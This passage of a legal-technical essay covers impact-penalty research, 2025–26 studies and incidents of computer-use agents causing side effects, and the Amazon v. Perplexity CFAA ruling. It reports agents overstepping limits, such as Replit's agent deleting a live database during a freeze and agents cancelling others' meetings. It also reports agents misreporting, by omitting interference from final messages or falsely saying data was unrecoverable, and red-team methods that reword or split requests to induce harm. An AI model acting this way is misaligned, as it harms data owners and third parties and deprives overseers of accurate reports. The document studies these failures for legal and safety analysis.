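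Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. They compared it with an agent that had the same training algorithm but no penalty:

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Making patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
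| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Making patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Making patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These are good results for a method that included no instruction to protect green cells. But the researchers tested each agent only in the environments where it had trained. In two of the tasks, a cruder penalty on any changed cell prevented more side effects, though the agents earned less reward. The method also restrains only learned behavior, so an agent can still do serious damage while training.

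Scale was a persistent problem. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a system with just thirty files, each present or absent, has more than a billion states. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tried rewarding the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks. An exact version caused no side effects in puzzles with two movable boxes, but it ran out of memory with three. An approximate version handled three boxes and caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the method.

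Lindner and colleagues also questioned whether the size of a change is a good guide to harm. An agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste, in their example, might choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline either, since a car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash. The range of useful penalty weights can also be narrow, so a designer who gradually lowers the weight may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

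### Counting effects on other people

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure the agent's own options. If an agent changed the password on a client's account and kept the new one, it would lose few options itself, but the client would be locked out. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead added the expected future reward of others to the agent's objective. When the agent finishes, it receives

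α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s)

where r₁ is its own reward and s is the final state. Each V is a possible account of how good that state is for others, and P(V) is the probability that the account is right. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent weighs itself and others.

In one experiment, two agents each needed the only key to a factory. The parameter α₂ set how much weight the first agent gave to effects on the second. With α₂ near zero, the first agent left with the key and the second scored −123. With a slightly higher α₂, the first agent gave up one point to return the key, and the second scored −33. With α₂ above 1, the first agent let the second go first.

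This is closer to the law's concern with other people, but an agent can protect someone's welfare without their consent. In another example, one agent has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. A second agent that gives the owner's welfare a little weight goes around the garden. If it gives the owner's welfare a lot of weight, it gives up 50 points to build a fence without asking the owner, which forces a third agent to take a longer route. The method also needs a realistic estimate of what others value, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not try to obtain.

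### Size of impact and lack of permission

An impact penalty measures how much changed, while liability for unauthorized interference depends on whose property changed and whether the owner agreed. Suppose file A belongs to a client who never agreed to its deletion, and file C is the firm's own draft, which a manager told the agent to delete. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.045 for deleting A and 0.451 for deleting C. Swapping the owners would not change either number, because the formula has no term for ownership.

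A small impact does not show that the owner agreed to it. A company can lawfully have an agent erase a million of its own records if no other duty requires it to keep them. But California's statute covers a person who knowingly accesses a system and alters any data without permission, even if the change is one digit in a client's list of bank accounts and takes seconds to reverse. Size does matter elsewhere in the law, for example in the CFAA's $5,000 minimum and in the harm that *Hamidi* requires for trespass, so an agent with a good impact penalty might cause fewer claims and smaller losses.

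Such a penalty could miss much of the harm in the bookkeeper example. Deleting the client's folder would incur a large penalty if there was no other copy. Switching off the client's backups would incur a very small one because the agent can switch them on again, unless the agent simulated events far enough ahead to include a disk failure. The portal's slowdown might incur no penalty because the portal recovers by itself, although temporary impairment is enough for the English offense.

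The researchers wanted a safeguard for cases in which nobody had told the agent what mattered, and a reversible mistake at least leaves the owner able to object and get the data back. They also knew that change was only a proxy for harm. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people care about harm to others, and that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They mentioned ownership too, but under the separate problem of supervision. Their example was a cleaning robot that should treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray cellphone, which "might belong to someone". Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent asks a human overseer what it may change. This comes closer to getting permission, but for the client's folder the overseer would probably be the bookkeeper, who could not consent for the client.

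### Permission in methods since 2025

Some later work adapts impact penalties to agents built on language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the form of attainable utility preservation but replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from separate overseers. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on favors that harm an absent team. In cases set up as traps, the penalty reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, partly because the agents did fewer favors. The penalty depends on harm to that team, regardless of whether it agreed.

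Other methods represent permission more directly, as rules. *RLVP* (2026) penalizes an agent during training for breaking rules such as "do not repeat a request that was just refused", which covers only refusals that somebody has already expressed. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, which limits each tool call to the privileges it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes file systems that can undo an agent's changes and block sensitive access. Such rules could record an owner's wishes, but somebody would have to find out what those wishes were and write them down.

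Researchers in this area have not settled whose consent should count. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question for bystanders who never dealt with the agent. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASHBENCH*, note that an agent's technical privileges do not show who owns a running task or whether anyone has authorized its disruption. In 44.5% of their test runs, agents finished their own task by making another task fail.

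## What computer-use agents damage in tests and in ordinary use, 2025 and 2026

By 2026 millions of people were running agents on real computers, so researchers no longer had to study side effects in gridworlds. The two facts about each accident that matter most in law are whether the damaged thing belonged to the user or to somebody else, and whether the agent had been told to leave it alone or could have inferred that from the information it had. Most researchers set out to measure harm rather than lack of permission, so readers often have to find these facts in the details of the cases.

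### Reports from ordinary use

The broadest evidence from ordinary use is in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. The paper excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. It classifies 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (somebody had demonstrated a way to attack) and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

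Among the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. Overwriting can do as much harm as deletion, as when some agents replaced working code with placeholders or emptied files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved harm that nobody could fully reverse.

In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the folder the agent was working in, to system files, the user's other files or secrets. The researchers recorded where each file was but not who owned it, so this figure doesn't show whether the agents harmed other people's property. The agents ran on the user's machine with the user's privileges, so the user was probably the usual victim. Few of the cases would support a claim for unauthorized interference, but many of the same errors could happen on a shared drive. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and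 instead deleted the user's home directory, which that symbol normally stands for.

In 56 of the 290 reports, the model did not follow instructions. Sometimes it acknowledged a rule and then broke it. In other cases, the software had dropped the rule from the model's working text when it condensed a long session. In another 50 reports, the model understood the task but did more than the user asked. For example, one user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code.

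Human approval often failed too. In 80 reports, actions went ahead without individual review, for example because users had turned off the approval prompts. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. A user who can't tell that a command will erase a folder has hardly agreed to the erasure by approving it, although a court might still fault the user for clicking.

These percentages do not measure how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident, people are more likely to post about dramatic losses, and a loss that nobody notices is not among the 290 reports. Claude Code's 97 reports and Cursor's 37 do not show which product is safer, since the researchers did not adjust for how much each is used. The figures also include 49 exploits, which are deliberate attacks. But the sample is good evidence that certain accidents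 recur, which is most of what a court would need to decide whether someone should have anticipated them.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, whose AI agent builds and runs software from requests in ordinary language. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

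Lemkin had declared a freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still write to the live database. When its queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands. SaaStr accepted part of the blame because it had not realized that the preview and development versions of its software shared a single database.

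The agent then wrote that Lemkin could not restore the data by rolling back the database, according to Fortune (2025). He tried anyway and recovered it. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", a word many headlines repeated. A model generates such an explanation when asked for one, and the explanation is weak evidence of why the software ran the commands.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported, and said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones. Replit's documentation now describes that separation, which keeps later changes during development from directly altering live data.

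The prohibition was clear, and under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *Thomas* the deletion was damage without permission. But nobody at Replit or SaaStr intended it, so it was not a crime under the CFAA's damage offense. The data also belonged to the user's own company, which could seek a remedy under its contract with Replit. A client whose records were in the same database might have no contract with Replit, and the deletion would have lacked that client's permission even if Lemkin had not declared a freeze.

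### Innocent requests with harmful results

Jones and colleagues tested how easily a harmless request can lead to harm. They started with 66 Linux desktop tasks from the OSWorld collection. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible harm and reworded the request slightly to make that harm more likely. An agent then carried out the request. If no harm followed, the language model revised the wording based on that attempt, for up to ten rounds. Other models filtered out wording that was unrealistic or openly asked for the harm.

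The table gives the share of starting requests that eventually produced harm when GPT-5 did the rewording:

| Agent | Operating system tasks | Tasks across several programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (120 requests in all) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

For Haiku and Operator, the researchers counted only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. The rates therefore measure how often a determined search finds a dangerous wording, not how often an ordinary request goes wrong. Most successful searches needed more than one rewording. Human reviewers confirmed only 79.5% of a sample of harms flagged by the automatic scorer.

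Still, the dangerous requests were ones a real person might make. The researchers gave 117 of them, all checked by people, to seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the requests caused harm in at least one of three attempts. Vague requests to clean up, like the bookkeeper's, repeatedly led agents to delete too much.

The harm in these tests generally fell on the user. The agent had to infer unstated limits from common practice, such as keeping data unless someone asks to have it removed.

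*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes OS-Blind, a test of 300 tasks written by hand. The user's request is always innocent. In 159 tasks the danger comes from the agent's surroundings, such as a phishing page or a false pop-up. In the other 141 the agent does harm by carrying out the request, for example by forwarding an outsider a document that contains passwords. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each caused harm in more than 90% of tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48.0%. These figures are higher than single-attempt rates would be, because a task counted if any of three attempts caused harm.

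The category closest to ordinary side effects, which the researchers call system sabotage, has only 14 tasks. Sonnet caused harm in six of them and Opus in three. Of the harms tested, phishing mostly hurts the user, while forged documents and abusive messages hurt other people. Nobody warned the agent, but the evidence was usually on the screen or in a file it could open. In the tasks with malicious code, both Claude models relied on the project's introductory file and ran the setup script without looking inside it.

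A deployer can make this worse by dividing a job among several agents. Sonnet's harm rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7% in a system where one model planned the work and another operated the screen. To find out why, the researchers took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused on its own and replaced each request with the planner's list of small steps, which raised the harm rate from 27.9% to 79.1%. A step such as typing a username looks harmless even when the whole job does not.

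### Agents that displace other work

The ClashBench test by Xie and colleagues comes closer to the legal problem. In each of its 268 cases, one task is already running and holds a resource that a second task needs, such as a file lock, a graphics processor or a meeting room. The researchers checked that the second task worked when the resource was free and failed or slowed down when it was not. They then asked an agent to do the second task. The agent was technically able to stop the first task, but in the basic version nobody had authorized it to do so.

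Agents completed their own task at the other task's expense in 44.5% of runs overall, ranging from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in Claude Code. In a model's review of the logs, agents deliberately acted against the other task in 57.1% of runs, whether or not the action succeeded. Agents explicitly identified the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and they interfered more often in those runs than in the rest. When an agent deliberately displaced the other task, its final message mentioned neither the conflict nor the interference 31.9% of the time.

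When the researchers added a sentence asking the agent to avoid affecting existing processes, the rate fell by about six percentage points but was still 38.2%. When they instead added a sentence authorizing the agent to stop local processes, the rate rose by about the same amount.

In the 248 cases about computing resources, the first task might have been the user's own. In some of the 20 cases about everyday arrangements, it more clearly belonged to someone else. In one, a user asked for a room for a client meeting. Qwen3.8-Max canceled another team's recurring meeting, took the room and reported only that it had made the booking. The calendar let the agent cancel the entry, but the team had not agreed to lose its room. Agents displaced the first task in 26.9% of runs on the everyday cases.

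The rate was lowest, at 13.9%, when the two tasks competed for capacity such as processing power, the nearest equivalent here to slowing down a portal. All these rates come from a stress test in which every case contained a conflict and agents could run commands without human approval, so they do not measure how often agents disrupt other people's work in a normal office.

### Warnings that agents see and do not act on

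In every *SEAM* task (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the person at risk is a third party who takes no part in the conversation. A user might ask an agent to handle an email about booking a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and a separate page records that Mei Lin is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The agent has to combine the two facts to recognize the danger.

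The researchers built 600 such scenarios and changed one thing at a time. One version stated the danger in a sentence in the requester's email, and another moved that sentence to the user's instruction. They also used a harmless version, with cooler water, to check that the agent could do the job at all. The website's own log recorded each booking, so they didn't need an AI judge to decide whether the agent had made it.

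| Model and reasoning setting | Harm, no warning | Harm, warning in email | Harm, warning from user | Harmless version completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, none | 78.0% | 57.6% | 7.4% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, high | 51.9% | 18.0% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high | 47.3% | 28.4% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

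The OpenAI and Anthropic models were far safer, though partly because they did less. Three of their five configurations completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless tasks.

Some agents noted a danger in their reasoning and went ahead anyway. In 81% to 87% of the harmful runs by a later DeepSeek version, the conflict appeared in its reasoning before it confirmed the booking. One agent noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then booked the scan. If a human clerk had written that note, it would be strong evidence that the clerk knew of the danger. But liability under the computer misuse statutes depends on what a person knew, and the user may never have read the agent's reasoning.

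The difference between the two warnings matters to system owners because they can rarely write the user's instruction and have to rely on what the agent finds on the screen, such as a folder label, a banner or a set of terms. Zhou and colleagues also replaced some of the safety limits with plain rules, for example that a booking must not exceed £250. When the rule appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke it in every run without reasoning and in 92.6% of runs with reasoning. A notice that a human visitor would read as "keep out" may therefore do little to stop some agents, unless the user or deployer repeats it in the instruction.

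SEAM is better evidence about notice than about interference with data. Most of the harms it covers are physical, such as allergic reactions, and the user was usually entitled to make a booking. Only 31 of its 150 underlying rules concern matters such as confidentiality, expired consent or authority over money.

### How reliable the scores are

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five automatically scored tests of ability had recorded as failures, and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task in a way that the scoring program did not accept. In another 4.7%, the task was broken, for instance because a search engine blocked the agent.

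Subtracting 15.3% from the harm rates above would not correct them. Dong and colleagues examined none of the four safety tests, and they checked only recorded failures to complete a task, so they could not measure how often a test wrongly records a success. Scoring errors could also make a harm rate either too high or too low. ClashBench, for example, counts a run only if the agent finishes its own task, so a scorer that overlooked a finished task would make the rate too low. The safety researchers' checks of their own scoring are more relevant. Xie and colleagues found that their judge of deliberate interference was right in 98% of 50 sampled cases, compared with the 79.5% that Jones and colleagues reported.

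When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of their two AI reviewers changed 12 verdicts and the other changed 13, so a firm that keeps only text logs may struggle to prove what its agent did. The audit also found that 29.5% of the genuine failures consisted of an agent repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times. That would not burden a server, but a script with the same fault could send requests much faster.

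### What a deployer can now foresee

Negligence generally depends on whether a reasonable person would have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred, not its exact course. By late 2026, a deployer could not plausibly claim surprise when an agent with write access deleted live data or went too far in carrying out a vague request to clean up. The Replit case made international news, and similar losses followed. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that in April 2026 the company PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. Its founder blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, but the online reaction went against him. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.

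It is also foreseeable that an agent will break a written rule if it is technically able to. Lemkin's eleven warnings did not protect his database, and a polite instruction made only a modest difference in ClashBench. Instructions are still worth giving, since the user's warning prevented most of the harm in SEAM. But a deployer that relies on an instruction alone when it could have withheld the power to delete will have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care with the only copy of somebody else's data.

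A deployer should expect an agent on a shared system to move other people's work out of the way when it blocks the agent's task, and should expect some agents to report success without mentioning this. In 68% of the file cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A firm that checks only the agent's final message is therefore supervising it poorly and may learn of the damage from the client.

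There is less evidence about the bookkeeper's other two acts. None of these tests measured how often an agent uses a saved password to enter an outside company's account and change its settings, although the intrusions that AI companies disclosed from July 2026 make such entry easier to anticipate. The tests also provide little data on agents overloading a remote website while looking something up. A firm would therefore have a better case that the switched-off backups or the slow portal were unexpected than that the deleted folder was.

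Recklessness requires that the bookkeeper was aware of the risk, and the publication of a study does not establish that. A prosecutor would need more direct evidence, such as an earlier deletion at the firm or a warning the bookkeeper had read in the product, like the one Anthropic gave users of its desktop agent. A client suing for negligence would not have to prove awareness and could rely on what a careful firm would have learned before giving an agent access to other people's records.

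## Amazon v. Perplexity and the question of who accesses a website

A court has to decide whose act it is judging before it can decide whether anyone was reckless or careless. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on this in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. It held that when an AI agent shops on Amazon through a customer's own browser, it is probably the customer, not the agent's supplier, who accesses Amazon's computers. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent. The case was about entering a website rather than deleting or altering data, so it only partly addresses who is responsible for a side effect.

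### Amazon's objections to Comet

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. A customer can ask the Assistant to compare products on Amazon or buy one.

On October 31, 2025, Amazon wrote to Perplexity's chief executive to demand that Comet's agents stay out of its store. The letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), cited the CFAA and California's CDAFA. Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and demanded that the agents identify themselves. Browsers normally send websites a label with their name and version, so a store cannot easily tell an agent from a person if the agent's label looks like Chrome's.

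Amazon sued four days later in San Francisco. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which Amazon called Comet's visits a trespass and said that using "code rather than a lockpick" made them no less unlawful. Perplexity called Amazon's threats bullying.

The companies also disagreed about Amazon's motive. Perplexity argued that Amazon cared less about security than about customers seeing fewer advertisements, while Amazon said it was worried about a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw. Amazon does have money at stake. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue for the previous year at $68 billion, about a tenth of its total revenue. But an agent that can spend a customer's money is also a real security concern, and the CFAA does not require an owner to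 have a good reason for denying access.

### How the Assistant reaches Amazon

The outcome depended on which computers communicated with each other. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) reproduces the appeal court's description of what happens when a customer asks for an item on Amazon:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the customer's browser is showing.
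2. It sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.

The customer's browser then sends the resulting requests to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Amazon therefore receives requests from its customer's computer, but the instructions behind them come from Perplexity.

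### The injunction of March 2026

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a defendant until the court decides the case. Jones Day (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated both statutes. She barred the company from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. She also ordered it to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

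Judge Chesney relied on *Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that users' consent no longer protected a company after Facebook told it to stop. The facts look similar, since Perplexity's customers had let the Assistant into their password-protected accounts, and the Assistant kept visiting those accounts after Amazon sent Perplexity a letter.

The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it about a week later. McCarthy, a lawyer who writes about web scraping, criticized the decision in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* for ignoring the one new issue in the case, that the software was acting for a user rather than merely collecting data. That criticism is fair, because *Power Ventures* applies only once a court has found that the company itself entered the website.

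### The arguments on appeal

Perplexity told the courts that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The digital rights group EFF, Firefox maker Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organizations supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). A browser maker has a clear interest in the case because every browser helps users reach websites, including some whose owners would prefer different visitors or software. A rule that made the developer responsible for the user's visits could apply well beyond AI.

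The American Civil Liberties Union, its Northern California affiliate and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) on the same side. According to the Knight Institute's later summary, they urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the two statutes. Journalists and researchers also use software to study websites whose owners might prefer they didn't.

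The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. Many publishers depend on advertisements and subscriptions, so they could lose revenue if readers send agents to collect the news for them. They have much the same reason as Amazon to want a legal veto over agents' access.

At the oral argument, the judges asked whether the agents or their users accessed the site, and whether Perplexity had the intent the law requires. Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

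### A tool, and the person who uses it

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. The panel was Judge Tung, Judge Milan Smith and District Judge John Hinderaker, according to SCC Online (2026).

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists five things Amazon had to prove, including unauthorized access and the usual minimum of $5,000 in losses. The panel decided the CFAA claim on access alone.

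The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the panel read that word to mean a person. McCarthy quotes the definition the panel relied on, which comes from the federal firearms laws and includes individuals, corporations and other organizations. The Assistant is none of these, and the panel wrote that it is a tool, "however advanced", so it cannot itself access a computer in the statute's sense.

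This step settles less than many summaries of the case suggest, because the panel still had to decide who was using the Assistant. Perplexity is a corporation, so it is a person under the same definition, and a person can access a computer with a tool. Robert Morris, for example, was found guilty even though his worm was what entered other people's machines.

The court held that access means "entering a computer system itself", so it looked at which computers had communicated with Amazon's. Perplexity's servers communicated with the customer's browser, and only the browser communicated with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not accessed them.

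In Orin Kerr's terms, the definition treats a computer as a place rather than a machine. Amazon would have had a stronger case on the machine view, because commands that Perplexity's servers selected reached Amazon's machines, although they passed through a customer's browser.

The panel used the same point about connections to distinguish this case from *Power Ventures* and *BrandTotal*, another case involving Facebook. It did not overrule *Power Ventures*, which a three-judge panel normally cannot do. A website owner can still withdraw permission by letter from a company that itself connects to the site.

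### The rule of lenity and the California claim

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. It worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using agents.

This worry is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the result. The panel held that customers are the ones who access Amazon, which makes them the only people who could have committed the access offense. They are protected because they have permission. Amazon gave them accounts, and under *Power Ventures*, breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. The panel did not have to decide whether customers who send an agent are authorized, so their protection comes from the older cases rather than this one.

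Amazon's CDAFA claim failed for the same reason as its federal claim, although California's statute is broader. Several of its offenses apply to anyone who "causes" access. The panel said the inquiry still focuses on "the person accessing or causing the access" and regarded the customer as that person.

I find this the least convincing part of the ruling. A customer who asks for cheap headphones causes the visit to Amazon, but in an ordinary sense, so does the company whose servers direct the browser's clicks. The statute's definition of access also fits the machine view better than the place view. A California state court isn't bound by a federal court's reading of state law and could reasonably disagree.

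English law might also give a different answer. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, causing any computer to perform a function can be enough, even if the person's own machine never connects to the target. Perplexity's servers cause the customer's computer to perform functions, so the dispute would then be about whether the access was unauthorized and whether Perplexity knew that.

### What the panel left undecided

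The panel's holding covers only the meaning of access, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon.com on the evidence then before the court. The panel wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, for example for trespass to chattels. Because it was reviewing a preliminary injunction, it held only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and the case went back to the district court.

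The other injunction factors also favored Perplexity. The panel wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" and needlessly hold back a young technology, as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The ruling concerns only access, which matters for side effects because the damage offense in section 1030(a)(5)(A) depends on transmitting a command instead. If a developer's servers send a customer's browser a command to delete a file on somebody else's system, the developer has arguably caused the transmission of a command even though it never accessed that system. The ruling would not prevent a court from accepting this argument, but the victim would still have to prove intent to damage.

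EFF welcomed the ruling as a "commonsense technical interpretation" of the CFAA. McCarthy was also pleased but noted that Perplexity might not be "out of the woods". Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, was less sure that the ruling had settled much. He thinks it invites courts to examine what each supplier does to help its users, and that a supplier who does too much will cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the one who acts, rather than the user.

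Goldman's example is *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). As he understands the facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through its own internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. On the evidence the panel had, Perplexity did not relay customers' requests to Amazon this way, and that difference may be enough to reconcile the two cases. But reconciling them on that basis means that a small change in a product's design could change who is liable.

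### Agents on the company's own servers

Many agents, including OpenAI's cloud browser, run on remote machines instead of the user's computer. Meta launched another, an assistant called Muse, in September 2026. TechSpot reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and keeps the login details that users provide in secure storage. If Muse shops on Amazon, Meta's computers presumably send the requests.

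On the panel's reasoning, Meta looks much more like Power than like Perplexity, because Meta itself connects to Amazon's system and would have difficulty arguing that only the user had entered it. After Amazon clearly refused access, Meta could be accessing the site without authorization even if every user had agreed.

Meta could answer with *Cablevision*, another case that Goldman discusses. The cable company's customers could record television programs remotely, with the copies stored on the company's equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. By that reasoning, a Muse user who orders a stroller accesses Amazon no matter whose machine sends the request. However, *Cablevision* was a copyright case, and the Ninth Circuit emphasized the connection rather than who pressed the button.

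A rule that depends on the location of a server has some merit. The CFAA prohibits entering computers, and it is hard to say that a company has entered a computer it never communicates with. Developers can also understand the rule and design around it. But the owner's interest in deciding who uses its system is the same wherever the agent runs. A purchase through Comet and one through Muse may look identical to Amazon and place the same load on its servers.

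The rule also gives developers who want to avoid a claim by Amazon a reason to run agents on their customers' computers. An agent running there may have access to the customer's files and saved passwords, which may increase the harm it can do on that machine.

### Acts the user never requested

In *Amazon v. Perplexity* the customers wanted the Assistant to visit Amazon, so the panel had no reason to consider an agent that goes somewhere its user did not choose. The panel stressed that the Assistant "relies on direction from the user", and it is unclear how far its reasoning applies without that direction.

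In act (b), the bookkeeper's agent switched off a client's backups, and quite possibly nobody violated the access provision. The ruling suggests that if the agent runs in the bookkeeper's browser, any access is the bookkeeper's. But the offense requires a person to access the computer intentionally, and the bookkeeper did not know that the agent would open the account. The agent cannot commit the offense because it is a tool, and the developer did not connect to the client's system.

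At least in criminal law, a court should not avoid this result by treating everything the agent does as the user's intentional act. The panel invoked lenity because it did not want to make criminals of people who use agents for ordinary errands. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a drive should not become guilty of entering a stranger's computer because the agent did so on its own.

An agent that works for hours without direction is harder to judge. Suppose a user tells an agent to check a supplier's website every night and buy when the price falls. The user is asleep during each visit but chose the website and knows the agent will visit it, so it is reasonable to call the visits intentional. Now suppose the user asks only for the best price on office chairs, and the agent opens an account with a wholesaler whose terms exclude private buyers. The user chose the goal and perhaps expected the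 agent to visit some shops, but never considered this one.

How long the agent runs should therefore matter less than what its user knew about where it would go, since an agent can make an unexpected visit during a short task or repeat the same expected visit a thousand times during a long one.

The developer's knowledge may become more important as users give less direction. Perplexity's lawyers could say that the customer chose Amazon. If a developer's model instead chooses the website, decides to log in and selects each click, the claim that the customer alone is using the tool is much weaker, even if the customer's browser still sends the requests. The panel did not say how much control a developer needs before it becomes a user of its own tool.

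### Terms of service and the block on Muse

In a footnote, the panel said that its decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access through "private terms of service for its users". Such terms apply to Amazon's customers, although Amazon's lawsuit was against Perplexity.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to restore the injunction, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon would usually have 90 days, until December 9, to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

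On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it told the judges. The ruling is limited to the evidence the panel had, so new evidence could matter a great deal. For example, if Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, the main distinction from *Power Ventures* would disappear.

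The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse after Meta refused its request to remove Amazon from the assistant. Muse users now saw a pop-up saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use, to which customers had agreed. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords and payment details without seeing them. Constantin observes that both the block and the new complaint rely more on contract law than on hacking law. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider struggle over which company controls the relationship with the shopper.

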